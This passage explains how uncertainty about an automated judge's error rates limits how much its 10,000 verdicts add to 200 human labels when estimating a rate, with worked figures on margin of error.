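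Most of the information the first judge could add is lost because its error rates are uncertain. If a developer knew those rates exactly, combining 10,000 of the judge's verdicts with the 200 human labels would give an estimate as precise as one from about 1,100 human labels. Bounds on the error rates recover part of that lost precision, and tighter bounds recover more. With 200 human labels and no judge, the estimate of a true 5% rate would have a margin of error of about three points either way, so a developer who needs to tell 5% from 7% must get more human labels whichever judge they choose.
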